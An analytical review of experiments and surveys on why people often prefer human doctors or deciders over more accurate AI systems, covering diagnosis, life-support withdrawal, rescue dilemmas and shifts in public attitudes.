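One theory of what people go by applies to forecasts, where an error has a size. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, report nine studies with 4,820 participants. Their argument has four steps:

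1. Each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Being off by 2 instead of exactly right feels like a big difference, but being off by 12 instead of 10 hardly matters.
2. People will therefore risk a large error for a chance of a near-perfect answer.
3. In an unpredictable field, even the best possible algorithm is rarely near-perfect.
4. People think that a human forecaster, though worse on average, has a better chance of getting it exactly right, so they choose the human.

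A small example shows how this works. Suppose that an error of size *e* bothers someone by √*e*. An algorithm is always off by 4, which costs them √4, or 2. A human is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The human's average error is 5, but the average cost is

½ × √0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58.

This person picks the human, who is worse on average. They would switch only if the algorithm were always off by less than 2.5, half the human's average error. They have no preference for humans, but a researcher who knew only the averages might conclude that they would accept up to twice the algorithm's error to have one.

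To test the link with unpredictability, Dietvorst and Bharti gave people forecasting tasks with different amounts of randomness. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, yet the more random the task, the more often people relied on their own forecasts. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, this happened even when they recognized the algorithm was better on average. Other participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of perfection than to models with the same average performance.

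In a newer experiment close to the worked example, Dietvorst (2025, *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*) had 501 people predict the output of a "number machine" 20 times, then choose between their own next prediction and a model's. One group's model was always off by 1, while the other group's was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Both models had the same average error and expected payment, but 36 percent of those offered the first model used it, compared with 51 percent for the second. Participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 on average, so nearly half of those offered the second model turned down predictions that were more accurate on average than their own. Diminishing sensitivity therefore explains only part of their reluctance.

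People will also risk only so much for a perfect answer. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, 92 percent chose a model that was always off by 1 over one that was right twice in ten trials and off by 4 or 8 in the rest.

### When the error is a death

The theory explains little about choices where a single patient will either live or die, because there are no near misses and only the chance of death matters. If that chance is *p* and a death would cause someone distress *D*, their expected distress is *pD*. This is lower with the decider that has the lower *p*, however sensitivity changes with the size of an error. In Filiz's experiment, a service also either succeeded or failed, and the algorithm was more likely to succeed, so diminishing sensitivity would have led participants to choose it. Those who chose doctors to read the scans must have had another reason. Patients deciding for themselves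 may have other reasons too, such as a fear that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them.

The theory fits better where a life depends on a quantity, such as a drug dose. If the numbers in the worked example were dose errors, and being off by 4 milligrams were harmless but being off by 10 were fatal, the algorithm would kill nobody and the human would kill half the patients. Anyone who still felt about errors as the person in the example does would choose the human, but most people would presumably stop feeling that way once they knew what the errors did. Dietvorst acknowledges that preferences about real consequences may outweigh preferences about error, and that people may care more about averages when they set a policy for many cases. Filiz's managers were setting a policy for 100,000 customers.

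Dietvorst and Bharti nevertheless apply their theory to medicine and self-driving cars. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, they warn that winning people over in uncertain fields is "not a case of waiting until technology improves." For cars, the theory requires people to believe that human drivers are more likely than a machine to make a perfect decision, even if the machine crashes less. Some may believe this, but a passenger who wants to arrive unhurt has the best chance of a perfect trip with whichever driver crashes least. In Rosendorf and colleagues' drone experiment, modestly better performance won over many people, even though war is unpredictable.

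## Patients choosing between a doctor and a more accurate machine

The managers in Filiz's experiment chose for their customers, but patients bear the risk of a wrong diagnosis themselves. They can also doubt an accuracy figure because it describes other people's cases. When participants compared the track records of a doctor and a more accurate machine side by side, the average person preferred the machine. People favored the machine much less when accuracy was one feature among several and choosing it meant giving up a doctor's responsibility for the decision.

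### Equal and unequal records

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, look back on experiments they had published a year earlier. In six of them, the human and the AI had equally good records, and people tended to prefer the human. In the first, people were less likely to use care from an AI than from a comparable human. In the second, people would pay more to switch from an AI to an equally good human than to switch the other way.

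In three further experiments, participants rated their preference between a human provider and a second provider, either human or AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. The second provider's record was equal to the first's, slightly better or much better. The table gives the average ratings when the second provider was an AI with a better record.

| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
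|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Judging whether a case is an emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are on the AI's side of the scale. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, calculated that chance was unlikely to explain any of them, although the lower limit for the first was only 4.07. They objected that Longoni's team had described people as resistant to medical AI even when it performed better, but the team had found that people preferred a better AI to a worse human less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse human. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject the machine.

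The researchers also describe people as less sensitive to performance when one provider is an AI. The results don't clearly support this, because a better record raised preference for the AI by about as much as it raised preference for a second human. The AI started lower, as if it had a fixed handicap that a large enough advantage in performance could overcome. A slight advantage was enough for the average participant, but an average score of 4.64 is compatible with a large minority having preferred the human.

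In a fourth experiment, Longoni and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81, 84 or 87 percent) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The type of provider influenced choices most, accuracy slightly less and price much less. The least accurate provider would make 19 errors per 100 and the most accurate 13, so choosing a human over a machine could add at most 6 errors per 100, or 0.46 extra errors for each error the machine makes.

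People varied much more in how they weighed the provider being a machine than in how they weighed accuracy. The average weight on the provider being a machine was -29.8, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If those weights followed a bell curve, about 28 percent of people preferred the machine to a doctor with the same accuracy and price.

The published table from this experiment can't be used to calculate whether greater accuracy makes up for the provider being a machine, because it doesn't state what change in accuracy its weight stands for. In *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* (2020), Pezzo and Beckstead argue that the experiment itself can't answer the question, because each participant saw only some of the 18 possible combinations. That goes too far, since a model that adds up the weights can predict choices nobody faced.

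### Patients who think they are exceptions

Longoni's team attributed the preference for a human to "uniqueness neglect", people's worry that a machine will treat everyone alike and miss what is different about them. In later experiments that fit this explanation, the resistance disappeared when the AI's care was personalized, when the patient was someone other than the participant, or when a human provider made the final decision with the AI's support.

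The result for other patients conflicts with people's reluctance to let a computer decide about a stranger's child. People may have two separate objections to machines. They may worry that a machine will misjudge them, and they may also think machines shouldn't make moral decisions for anyone. Screening a stranger for disease doesn't strongly raise either concern.

Pezzo and Beckstead point out that people who think they are exceptions may not believe the stated accuracy applies to them. If so, they choose the doctor because they think the doctor is more accurate, and they aren't knowingly accepting extra errors.

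Some patients could be right to choose a doctor over a machine that is more accurate on average, because the machine may do worse on unusual cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor misdiagnoses 15 percent of patients, whether their cases are typical or unusual. The machine misdiagnoses 10 percent overall, but 20 percent of the unusual fifth of patients and 7.5 percent of the rest. The unusual patients are better off with the doctor. But if half of all patients consider themselves unusual, at least 30 in every 100 patients are wrong about it, and they double their risk of misdiagnosis by choosing the doctor.

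The evidence that feeling unique drives people's choices is not entirely consistent. In *Effects of algorithm accuracy, convenience, and sense of uniqueness*, Pezzo, Brooks and Beckstead (2021) asked people to imagine having a suspicious mole and to choose between waiting for a doctor and using an AI device immediately. They report different results for different measures of uniqueness.

### A specialist or a machine for suspected leukemia

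In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 American adults in early 2021 to choose between a doctor and a machine. Participants imagined that their family doctor suspected either leukemia, which can be fatal, or sleep apnea, which was disturbing their sleep. They could see a specialist or, for the same cost, go to a clinic where a nurse would take samples and a machine would do all the medical analysis. After the results were weighted to represent the US population, 47.1 percent chose the machine.

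Half the participants also read a statement from their doctor that studies in leading journals had proven the AI more accurate than even specialists. This multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 1.48. If the effect was the same in the population as in the sample, the statement raised the share choosing the AI from about 42 percent to 52 percent, and nearly half of those who read it still chose a specialist.

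That is a much smaller shift than Rosendorf's team found with drones, where a modest advantage raised the machine's share from 14 to 62 percent. Two differences in design could explain this. Rosendorf's team compared an advantage with a stated tie, while Robertson's comparison group read nothing about relative accuracy. That group could already have assumed that the AI was better, especially since all participants read that it became more accurate with each case. The doctor's statement also gave no number, so patients could have assumed the advantage was tiny.

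The disease made no difference to people's choices (odds ratio 0.98). Judging by the standard error, the true effect is unlikely to exceed about 5 percentage points either way. Filiz's team had found a larger difference between serious and trivial services, but in a small sample. Robertson's study is a better test of whether seriousness matters in medical diagnosis, because it changed only the illness and kept the service the same.

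Before the survey, the researchers interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona. Most said they would see only an oncologist about possible leukemia, even after hearing that the AI laboratory was more accurate. Some expected God to work through human physicians, and people with that belief may accept the accuracy figures and still choose the doctor. In the survey, people who considered religion important also had lower odds of choosing the AI (odds ratio 0.64), a difference slightly larger than the effect of the accuracy statement.

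People who trusted AI companies more were also more likely to choose the machine. Each additional point of trust, on a scale from -5 to 5, was associated with 1.29 times the odds of choosing it. A 2-point difference in trust was associated with a larger difference in odds than reading the accuracy statement was. This is only a correlation, but patients who distrust the company that makes the machine may also distrust reports of its success.

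Some groups of real patients who may have a serious illness give similar answers. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers women at a clinic for breast symptoms. Compared with women under 40, those aged 50 to 69 had 1.6 times the relative risk of preferring a radiologist to a more accurate AI, rather than giving a neutral answer. The figure for the oldest women was 1.84.

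### Whether being better is enough

The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues (2025) in *Psychological Bulletin*, reported by MIT Sloan, found that people tended to prefer AI when it was more capable and the task didn't require personal treatment. If both conditions were strictly necessary, people would always choose a doctor over a more accurate machine for tasks they regard as personal.

In Longoni's three comparisons, people on average preferred the better AI, even for surgery on their own heart, though their preference was weaker than it would have been for a better human. A need for personal treatment seems to raise the accuracy that people demand, but accuracy can still outweigh it. A meta-analysis can show that aversion is more common in some kinds of task, but tasks that feel personal also differ in other ways, such as how much people know about the machine's record, so the personal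 nature of the task may not be the cause.

Robertson's experiment varied accuracy and personal treatment independently. A promise that trained staff at the AI clinic would spend 45 minutes listening to the patient multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.27. A promise that the AI would use 36 measurements to produce a unique treatment plan multiplied them by only 1.11, an increase that could be due to chance. If people mainly feared that the machine would overlook their unusual features, which is called uniqueness neglect, the second promise should have raised the odds at least as much as the first. Perhaps they wanted someone to pay attention to them. But the two effects are not clearly different from each other, so this is only weak evidence against uniqueness neglect.

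### What makes up for losing the doctor

The Danish results appear to show the weakest preference for accuracy. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 people to make 12 choices. Each time, people could pick one of three AI systems that a hospital might use for their diagnosis or treatment, or reject all three. The systems varied in six features: the kind of decision, how well anyone could explain it, whether the AI was as good as a physician or better, who was responsible for the final decision, whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination, and whether the hospital would use it for severe disease.

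Responsibility accounted for 46.8 percent of the weight in people's choices, explanation for 27.3 percent and performance for 6.6 percent. Making a physician responsible instead of the system raised an option's score in the statistical model by 3.80 points, while replacing an AI that was as good as a physician with a "significantly better" one raised it by 0.59. If everything else is equal, the model implies that a person with the average weights has a 96 percent chance of choosing the less accurate system with a physician responsible over the more accurate system with no physician responsible.

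Several improvements together barely made up for not having a physician responsible for the decision. A system that is significantly better than a physician, as explainable as one, and tested for discrimination scores 0.08 if the system itself is responsible. A system that is only as good as a physician, unexplained, and not tested for discrimination scores 0.14 if a physician is responsible.

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 participants. People found algorithms hard to understand, but they also overestimated how well they understood human doctors' decisions. So people may want an AI to be as explainable as a physician partly because they overestimate what physicians can explain.

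How much weight people give to performance also depends on the range of performance a study offers. Ploug and colleagues left out systems worse than a physician, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have made performance matter more. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an American survey that did include them. In it, 3,000 adults chose between pairs of visits in which an AI would diagnose a rash. The AI performed worse than a general practitioner, about as well as one, about as well as a specialist, or better than a specialist. The visits also varied in whether a clinician was present and in the AI's training data and official approvals.

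A clinician's presence raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised that chance by 19.1 points, one as good as a specialist by 24.8, and one better than a specialist by 32.5. The researchers conclude that performance mattered most. The largest gain came from matching a general practitioner, while matching a specialist added another 5.7 points and surpassing one added 7.7 more.

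| Study | Improvement in the AI | Value of the improvement | Value of the doctor | Loss of the doctor made up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ploug and colleagues | As good as a physician to significantly better | 0.59 | 3.80 | 15% |
| Bracic and colleagues | Worse than a general practitioner to as good | 19.1 | 18.4 | 104% |
| Bracic and colleagues | As good as a general practitioner to as good as a specialist | 5.7 | 18.4 | 31% |
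| Bracic and colleagues | As good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist | 13.4 | 18.4 | 73% |

In the American survey, well over half of the effect of performance came from people avoiding an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to above a specialist's did not quite make up for losing the clinician. People seem to care more that a machine is at least as good as an ordinary doctor than about how much better it is.

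The Danish and American results still differ widely (15 against 73 percent), probably in part because the questions differed. A clinician who is present may only look at the result, while a responsible physician must answer for it. The American case was also milder. The possible diagnoses were dry skin, psoriasis and scabies, so nobody had to choose between having a doctor and having a better chance of survival. In Denmark, though, people gave only 1.5 percent of the weight to whether the AI would also handle severe disease.

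Both surveys described accuracy in words, so their results can't show how many errors people would accept. "Significantly better" might mean half as many errors or a tenth fewer. Some experiments leave accuracy out. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* (Jagemann, Wensing and colleagues, 2024) varied the provider, the cost and the waiting time, so it can estimate how much more people would pay or how much longer they would wait to see a doctor, but not how many more missed melanomas they would accept.

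In studies that measured how much people value accuracy, they put a low value on each percentage point. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review of 27 studies, found that people would pay between 8 and 26 US cents more, per month or per visit, for each 1 percent gain in diagnostic accuracy. At the higher rate, a 20-point gain would be worth $5.20. In one study people would trade 0.7 minutes for each 1 percent, and in another they would trade 111 minutes to keep accuracy at its current level. The studies covered different services, but their results fit the American pattern, in which people cared most about not getting worse care than they already had.

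### Machines that only advise

*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) reviews nine studies of cancer patients' views on care from an AI, a physician or both. In all nine, most patients preferred a physician who used AI. In one study, 166 of 199 patients wanted AI-assisted screening. Some patients would trust an AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

But people may think less of a doctor for using AI when they have no other option to compare. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician from one of four descriptions. Three said the physician used AI, for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment, and the fourth didn't mention AI. Mentioning AI for any purpose lowered ratings of the physician's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and people's willingness to book an appointment, by 8 to 13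 percent of the average rating. These results don't contradict the findings on cancer patients, who were comparing kinds of care. People judging a single physician may wonder why that one needs help.

People may hesitate over a machine's advice and still follow it. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed people X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken, supposedly from either an AI or humans. In the first experiment, 46 participants agreed with the two sources about equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice. The participants were not patients deciding about their own injuries, but they kept control of the decision, and under that condition they showed almost no aversion to the AI's advice.

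Robertson's team expected the AI clinic to be more popular if the family doctor would explain its results and incorporate them into a final opinion. Participants who read this did not differ significantly in their choices from those told they would just receive the results electronically. But the doctor promised to do the same with the specialist's results, so the promise gave people no particular reason to switch to the machine.

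### 83 percent against 36

Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its diagnostic system was right in 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36 percent. If these figures are taken at face value, choosing the physicians would mean 64 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases instead of 17. Few experiments on patients' choices have given the machine so large an advantage.

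A patient deciding whom to trust also needs to know how similar their own case is to those tested. Most people who see a doctor don't have one of the hardest cases. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent. The gap is still wide, but it amounts to about 1.7 extra wrong diagnoses by physicians for each error by the system. The cases were also simulated, and a real patient may describe symptoms badly or forget to mention them.

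The figure also depends on the doctors. A patient with a difficult illness would normally see a specialist, as in Robertson's leukemia story. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that, on realistic skin cases, doctors with more than ten years' experience of examining skin under magnification identified the condition correctly 74.2 percent of the time, against 72.2 percent for the best AI. The AI did about as well as mid-career dermatologists. Choosing it would not have improved accuracy for a patient who could see one of the most experienced doctors, but might have improved it a good deal for one who could see only a less experienced doctor.

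A machine with a better overall score can still lead to more deaths, because some errors are much more dangerous than others. When the task was only to separate malignant lesions from harmless ones, the AI did better than the doctors on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of cancers caught and the share of harmless lesions cleared. It scored 0.82 and cleared 94 to 97 percent of harmless lesions, so it must have caught only about 67 to 70 percent of cancers. McNulty notes that the doctors accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. A doctor who catches 85 percent of cancers and clears 75 percent of harmless lesions would have a balanced accuracy of 0.80, slightly below the AI's, but would miss 15 of every 100 cancers, while the AI would miss about 30. A patient whose priority is to avoid dying of melanoma should choose this doctor, but a researcher who saw only the two scores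 would wrongly call that choice algorithm aversion.

Robertson's experiment suggests how people might respond to news of a superior machine. Hearing about the scientific studies from their own doctor persuaded about one participant in ten. A headline from the company that built the system might persuade fewer, although the doctor gave no figures and the gap between 83 and 36 is striking. Patients also need to know the result when they choose, but Bracic and colleagues point out that clinics rarely tell them how well an AI performs. They may therefore have to choose without the figure that mattered most in the survey.

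## Ending life support and choosing whom to rescue

A patient with a suspicious mole and the doctor examining it both want a correct diagnosis, so they can agree that a machine with fewer errors is better. With life support, people disagree about what a better result would be. A hospital trying to minimize deaths would never switch off a ventilator, and most people don't want that. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) cites a Canadian survey in which 76 to 88 percent approved of withdrawing treatment from a patient unlikely to recover, depending on who had asked for it.

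Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because a machine can be right more often and still cause more deaths, as in skin cancer screening. In an invented example, 10 of 100 comatose patients would eventually wake. A machine that predicts nobody will wake is right 90 percent of the time, but a hospital that withdrew life support based on its predictions would kill all ten. Another machine correctly identifies those ten but wrongly predicts that 15 others will wake. It is right only 85 percent of the time, and acting on its predictions would kill none of the ten but would keep 15 people who would never wake on ventilators. Which machine is better depends on how bad it is to end the life of someone who would have woken, compared with prolonging the life of someone who won't. People have to make that judgment before they can use success rates to choose between the machines.

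### Switching off a ventilator

Laakasuo's team at the University of Turku in Finland ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Most of the experiments used a story set in 2051 about Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A senior physician or an advanced AI reviews his case and concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness. In the simplest version, one doctor, either human or robot, makes both the prognosis and the decision. Participants rated their approval of the decision from 1 to 7.

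In later versions, a senior physician or an AI only advised, and a junior physician or a robot reviewed the advice and decided. The table shows how much higher approval was for the human doctor than for the robot, or for the all-human team than for the average of two teams with an AI adviser.

| Participants | Comparison | Advantage when life support is switched off | Advantage when it is kept on |
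|---|---|---|---|
| 628 English speakers | Human or robot doctor | 0.76 | None |
| 301 Czech speakers | Human or robot doctor | 0.52 | Not significant |
| 285 Finnish speakers | All-human team or AI adviser | 0.57 | Not tested |
| 401 English speakers | All-human team or AI adviser | 0.77 | Not tested |

The published statistics for the first group imply that people approved of the human doctor about 0.86 points more for switching the ventilator off than for keeping it on. The difference for the robot was only about 0.1 points, so people had almost no preference about what it should do.

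Another 1,154 people read about all four combinations of human and machine, and each person rated both possible decisions. Approval of switching off life support fell steadily from the all-human team to the all-machine one, while approval of keeping Andy alive showed no such trend. The lack of a trend may hide two opposite effects. A back-calculation from the test statistics suggests that approval of keeping life support on was also lower when a robot made the final decision, by roughly two-fifths as much as approval of switching it off, and may have been slightly higher when the adviser was an AI.

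One explanation is that people trust the robot's prognosis less and would rather err toward keeping the patient alive. Suppose someone considers it 50 times as bad to switch off the ventilator of a patient who would have woken as to keep ventilating one who never will. They should switch it off only if the chance of waking is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Suppose they also think that when a doctor says a patient will never wake, the doctor is wrong 1 percent of the time, and that a robot is wrong 5 percent of the time. They will then approve of the doctor's decision to switch off the ventilator and disapprove of the robot's, even if they have no objection to machines as such.

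### What competence changed

To test this explanation, Laakasuo and colleagues told 1,089 people that the decider either was precise and praised by colleagues or constantly made mistakes. When both deciders were described as competent, people approved of switching off life support almost equally, and the gap of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. This result is consistent with the earlier gap having come from doubts about the robot's ability.

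However, a gap of 0.47 now appeared for keeping life support on. Averaged over both decisions, the competent human was still about 0.3 points ahead of the competent robot. If everyone accepts that Andy will never wake, keeping him on a ventilator is arguably the mistake, and people seem to have forgiven it more readily in a doctor. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, but my guess is that people may see a doctor who can't give up on a patient as humane, and a reliable machine that does the same as simply wrong.

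Laakasuo's team also varied accuracy directly. They told 1,097 people that a competent AI had switched off life support and that its past predictions had been correct a randomly chosen percentage of the time, between 77% and 97%. Half read that the AI could explain its method, and half that it couldn't. An explainable method raised approval by 0.21 points, as did about 12 more percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, going from 77% to 97% accuracy would raise approval by about 0.35 points, less than half the gap between doctor and robot in the first experiment.

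This is weak evidence that people care little about accuracy. No participant judged a human doctor, and a success rate also had little effect when Bigman and Gray's participants rated a single decider. Participants also read that the AI was much more accurate than a senior doctor could be, whether the figure given was 77 or 97 percent, which may have made the exact number seem unimportant. They did not learn which kind of error the AI made.

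### When the patient asks to die

In another experiment, 830 people read about an elderly, terminally ill patient who, unlike Andy, can say what he wants. He is conscious, feels that he is suffocating and repeatedly asks a human or robot doctor for help. Depending on the version, the doctor withholds a respirator, removes one, gives pain relief that also kills him, or deliberately ends his life with drugs.

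People again approved of the human more, by 0.43 points on average. The gap was statistically significant in every condition except removing the respirator, so Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that a conscious request may remove the objection to the machine. The data hardly support this. The gap in that condition was 0.29 points, and the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.70, so it may be no smaller than the average. The gap also did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

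The University of Turku's summary for the public, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), gives lethal injection as an example of a request that made the difference in approval between AI and human decisions disappear. In the experiment itself, however, people approved significantly less of a robot that deliberately ended the patient's life than of a human who did so.

### Two drunk boaters or one fisherman

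In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) studied a choice in which the number of deaths is certain. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into cold water and drift apart, and a lifeguard, either human or robot, has time to reach only the fisherman or the other two. Rescuing the fisherman means one more death than rescuing the other two.

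In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers approved of the robot 1.01 points more on a 7-point scale when it rescued the fisherman. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31, which could be due to chance. About 19,000 visitors to the website of Finland's public broadcaster also rated the robot's options, giving 6.32 to rescuing the fisherman and 2.94 to rescuing the drunk boaters. When an engine failure had caused the crash and nobody was to blame, they gave 4.93 to rescuing one person and 5.10 to rescuing two. Rescuing the extra person raised the rating by only 0.17 points, although visitors had just considered the version with drunk boaters, which may have affected their answers.

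Later experiments varied who was drunk. The table shows how much less acceptable people found a human-looking robot's decision than the same decision by a human.

| Decision | English speakers | Czech speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue one drunk fisherman, leave two sober boaters | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Rescue two drunk boaters, leave one sober fisherman | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| Rescue one, when all are drunk or all are sober | 0.49 | Not tested |
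| Rescue two, when all are drunk or all are sober | 0.05 (not significant) | Not tested |

People wanted robot lifeguards to save the larger group when the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, and they held robots to this more strictly than humans. When the larger group had caused the accident, most people gave priority to the innocent, whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot.

Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge robots more harshly than humans mainly when the robots break the rule that matters most in the situation. Across their experiments, people judged the robot 0.29 standard deviations more harshly than a human for rescuing the guilty, and about the same for rescuing the innocent. But the Andy case doesn't fit this pattern, because the robot lost approval for the decision that people liked better. Laakasuo, who also worked on the rescue experiments, and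 colleagues concede that they have no theory that predicts which decisions will lead people to judge robots and humans differently.

The rescue story also shows how a count of extra deaths can mislead. If human lifeguards always rescue the innocent fisherman and robots always rescue the two people who hit him, 100 such accidents would leave 200 people dead under the humans and 100 under the robots. Anyone who keeps the human lifeguards seems to accept twice as many deaths to keep a human deciding. But they might be just as happy with a robot programmed to rescue the fisherman, in which case they would be accepting the extra deaths to protect the innocent, not to keep a human deciding.

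### Sacrificing one miner to save four

Other experiments suggest that people are more willing to let a robot sacrifice one person to save several than to let a human do so. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people expected robots, more than humans, to make such a sacrifice. According to Sundvall's team, participants in that experiment blamed a human more for killing one person than for letting several die, but blamed a robot about equally for both. Participants also thought it was more wrong for the robot to do nothing.

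Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (2016), report three further experiments with about 2,000 people in total. In the scenario, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall unless a repairman or a repair robot diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. In the third experiment, the decider instead drops a heavy cart onto the track. Participants used a slider to rate how much blame the decider deserved. The table gives the blame for sacrificing one miner minus the blame for letting four die, so a negative number means more blame for doing nothing.

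| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | 20.1 | -7.4 |
| Second | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Third, text only | 30.7 | 0 |
| Third, with a picture | 17.7 | -5.1 |

Malle and Scheutz acknowledge that the second experiment failed to replicate the result. The third provides weaker evidence than it appears to, because the reported *p* of .031 for the text-only version matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .06. The version with a picture gave a *p* of .08.

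Even in the first experiment, the difference disappeared when participants read about directing the train "toward the single miner". It also appeared only for a robot drawn as a machine. People blamed a human-looking robot and an AI without a body much as they blamed a human. None of the three experiments found a significant difference between the mechanical robot and the human in whether people judged the decision morally wrong.

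Some later research points the same way. Sundvall's team cites work by Komatsu and colleagues in which people in Japan and the United States judged a robot more negatively than a human specifically for doing nothing. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), a human faced a similar dilemma and got advice from either a human or a robot. According to Sundvall and colleagues, people found the robot adviser more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended the sacrifice. The effect is probably real, but it is small and depends on wording and pictures.

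It may also have little to do with how many lives are saved. In the mine, the option that saves more people is also the only one in which the robot acts, and people may see no purpose in a repair robot that does nothing. Sundvall's team avoided this problem by making both rescues require action. Andy's case shows that people don't always want machines to act, since switching off the ventilator was the action they liked less from a robot.

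### Expecting machines to count only consequences

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue that people object to algorithms in moral trade-offs because they expect algorithms to base decisions only on consequences. If so, trying to reassure people by telling them that a machine saves more lives may instead confirm that expectation.

Two hypothetical hospital systems each save ten more lives a year than doctors do. One predicts more accurately which patients will recover. The other takes ventilators from patients with a small chance of survival and gives them to patients with a better one. The advertised benefit is the same, but someone who fears that a machine would treat their father as a poor use of a ventilator has good reason to fear the second system. They can't tell which system their hospital has bought unless it explains how the system saves those ten lives.

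This account implies that people should also object to humans who decide this way. The University of Kent studies fit that prediction. Participants expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian (inclined to do whatever produces the most good overall), and they trusted utilitarian advice less whether it came from a human or an AI.

In the experiments with miners, people sometimes blamed the robot less for the sacrifice, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the account, because blaming a decider is different from choosing one. Someone who thinks a robot can only calculate may hardly blame it for killing one miner, and for the same reason want a human at the controls.

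The rescue experiments are harder to reconcile with a general dislike of maximizing. When the victims were equally innocent, people found it worse for a robot than for a human to save one person instead of two. They apparently want a machine to count lives only when nothing else distinguishes the victims. Telling them that it can recognize those situations might reassure them more than telling them that it saves more lives.

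### More demand for human control in Switzerland

Public demand for human control can also grow while the technology improves. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023, after it. The survey covered seven decisions, from detecting fake news to discontinuing a patient's therapy, and gave four options for making each one: AI alone, AI with a human checking, a human with AI advice, or a human alone.

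Across all seven decisions, the share who wanted a human alone rose from 18 to 26 percent. Most people still wanted some combination of human and AI, though that share fell from 72 to 67 percent. For discontinuing therapy, the change depended heavily on language.

| Wanted only a human to decide on discontinuing therapy | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| German speakers | 28% | 32% |
| French speakers | 30% | 56% |

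The two groups started at almost the same level and had access to the same technology, so the new systems' abilities alone can't explain why they later diverged. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French- and German-language media may have covered AI differently, but they didn't test this. Comparing two dates also can't show that ChatGPT caused the change.

The survey didn't include information about how accurate the AI or the doctors were. Some people may have lowered their estimate of medical AI after reading about chatbots inventing facts, and evidence of good performance could persuade some of them to accept it again. Others may have thought for the first time about a machine ending treatment and disliked the idea. Both groups could have chosen the option "only a human". The second wave is also more than three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

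### Whether the remaining preference is a mistake

People may believe a machine makes fewer errors and still want a doctor to decide about life support. Critics can object that if the doctor's prognosis is wrong more often, some patients who would have woken will die, and having a human decide does nothing for them. Critics can add that people's judgments of machines shift with details as trivial as a drawing of the robot, which one would not expect if those judgments rested on a considered principle. A doctor's explanation may also be worth less than people think, as Cadario and colleagues' experiments suggest.

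A defender of the preference could reply that a prognosis is only part of the decision. Someone also has to consider what Andy would have wanted, what his family believes and how much a slim chance of waking is worth. A doctor can change the decision after hearing a reason nobody anticipated. If the doctor decides badly, the family can demand an explanation, complain or sue. A person may reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of error in return, much as people accept slower trials to have a defense and an appeal. Some would add the objection from dignity, which is also raised against autonomous weapons.

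The evidence supports neither side completely. The Danish patients who gave far more weight to a physician's responsibility than to better performance seem to have wanted someone to answer for the decision. But a doctor who takes an AI's advice can still weigh reasons and answer for the result, and approval of switching off Andy's ventilator also fell in that case. The defender might reply that a junior physician is unlikely to overrule an advanced AI, making the review a formality. The story said that the decider would reassess the recommendation, but participants could have doubted this.

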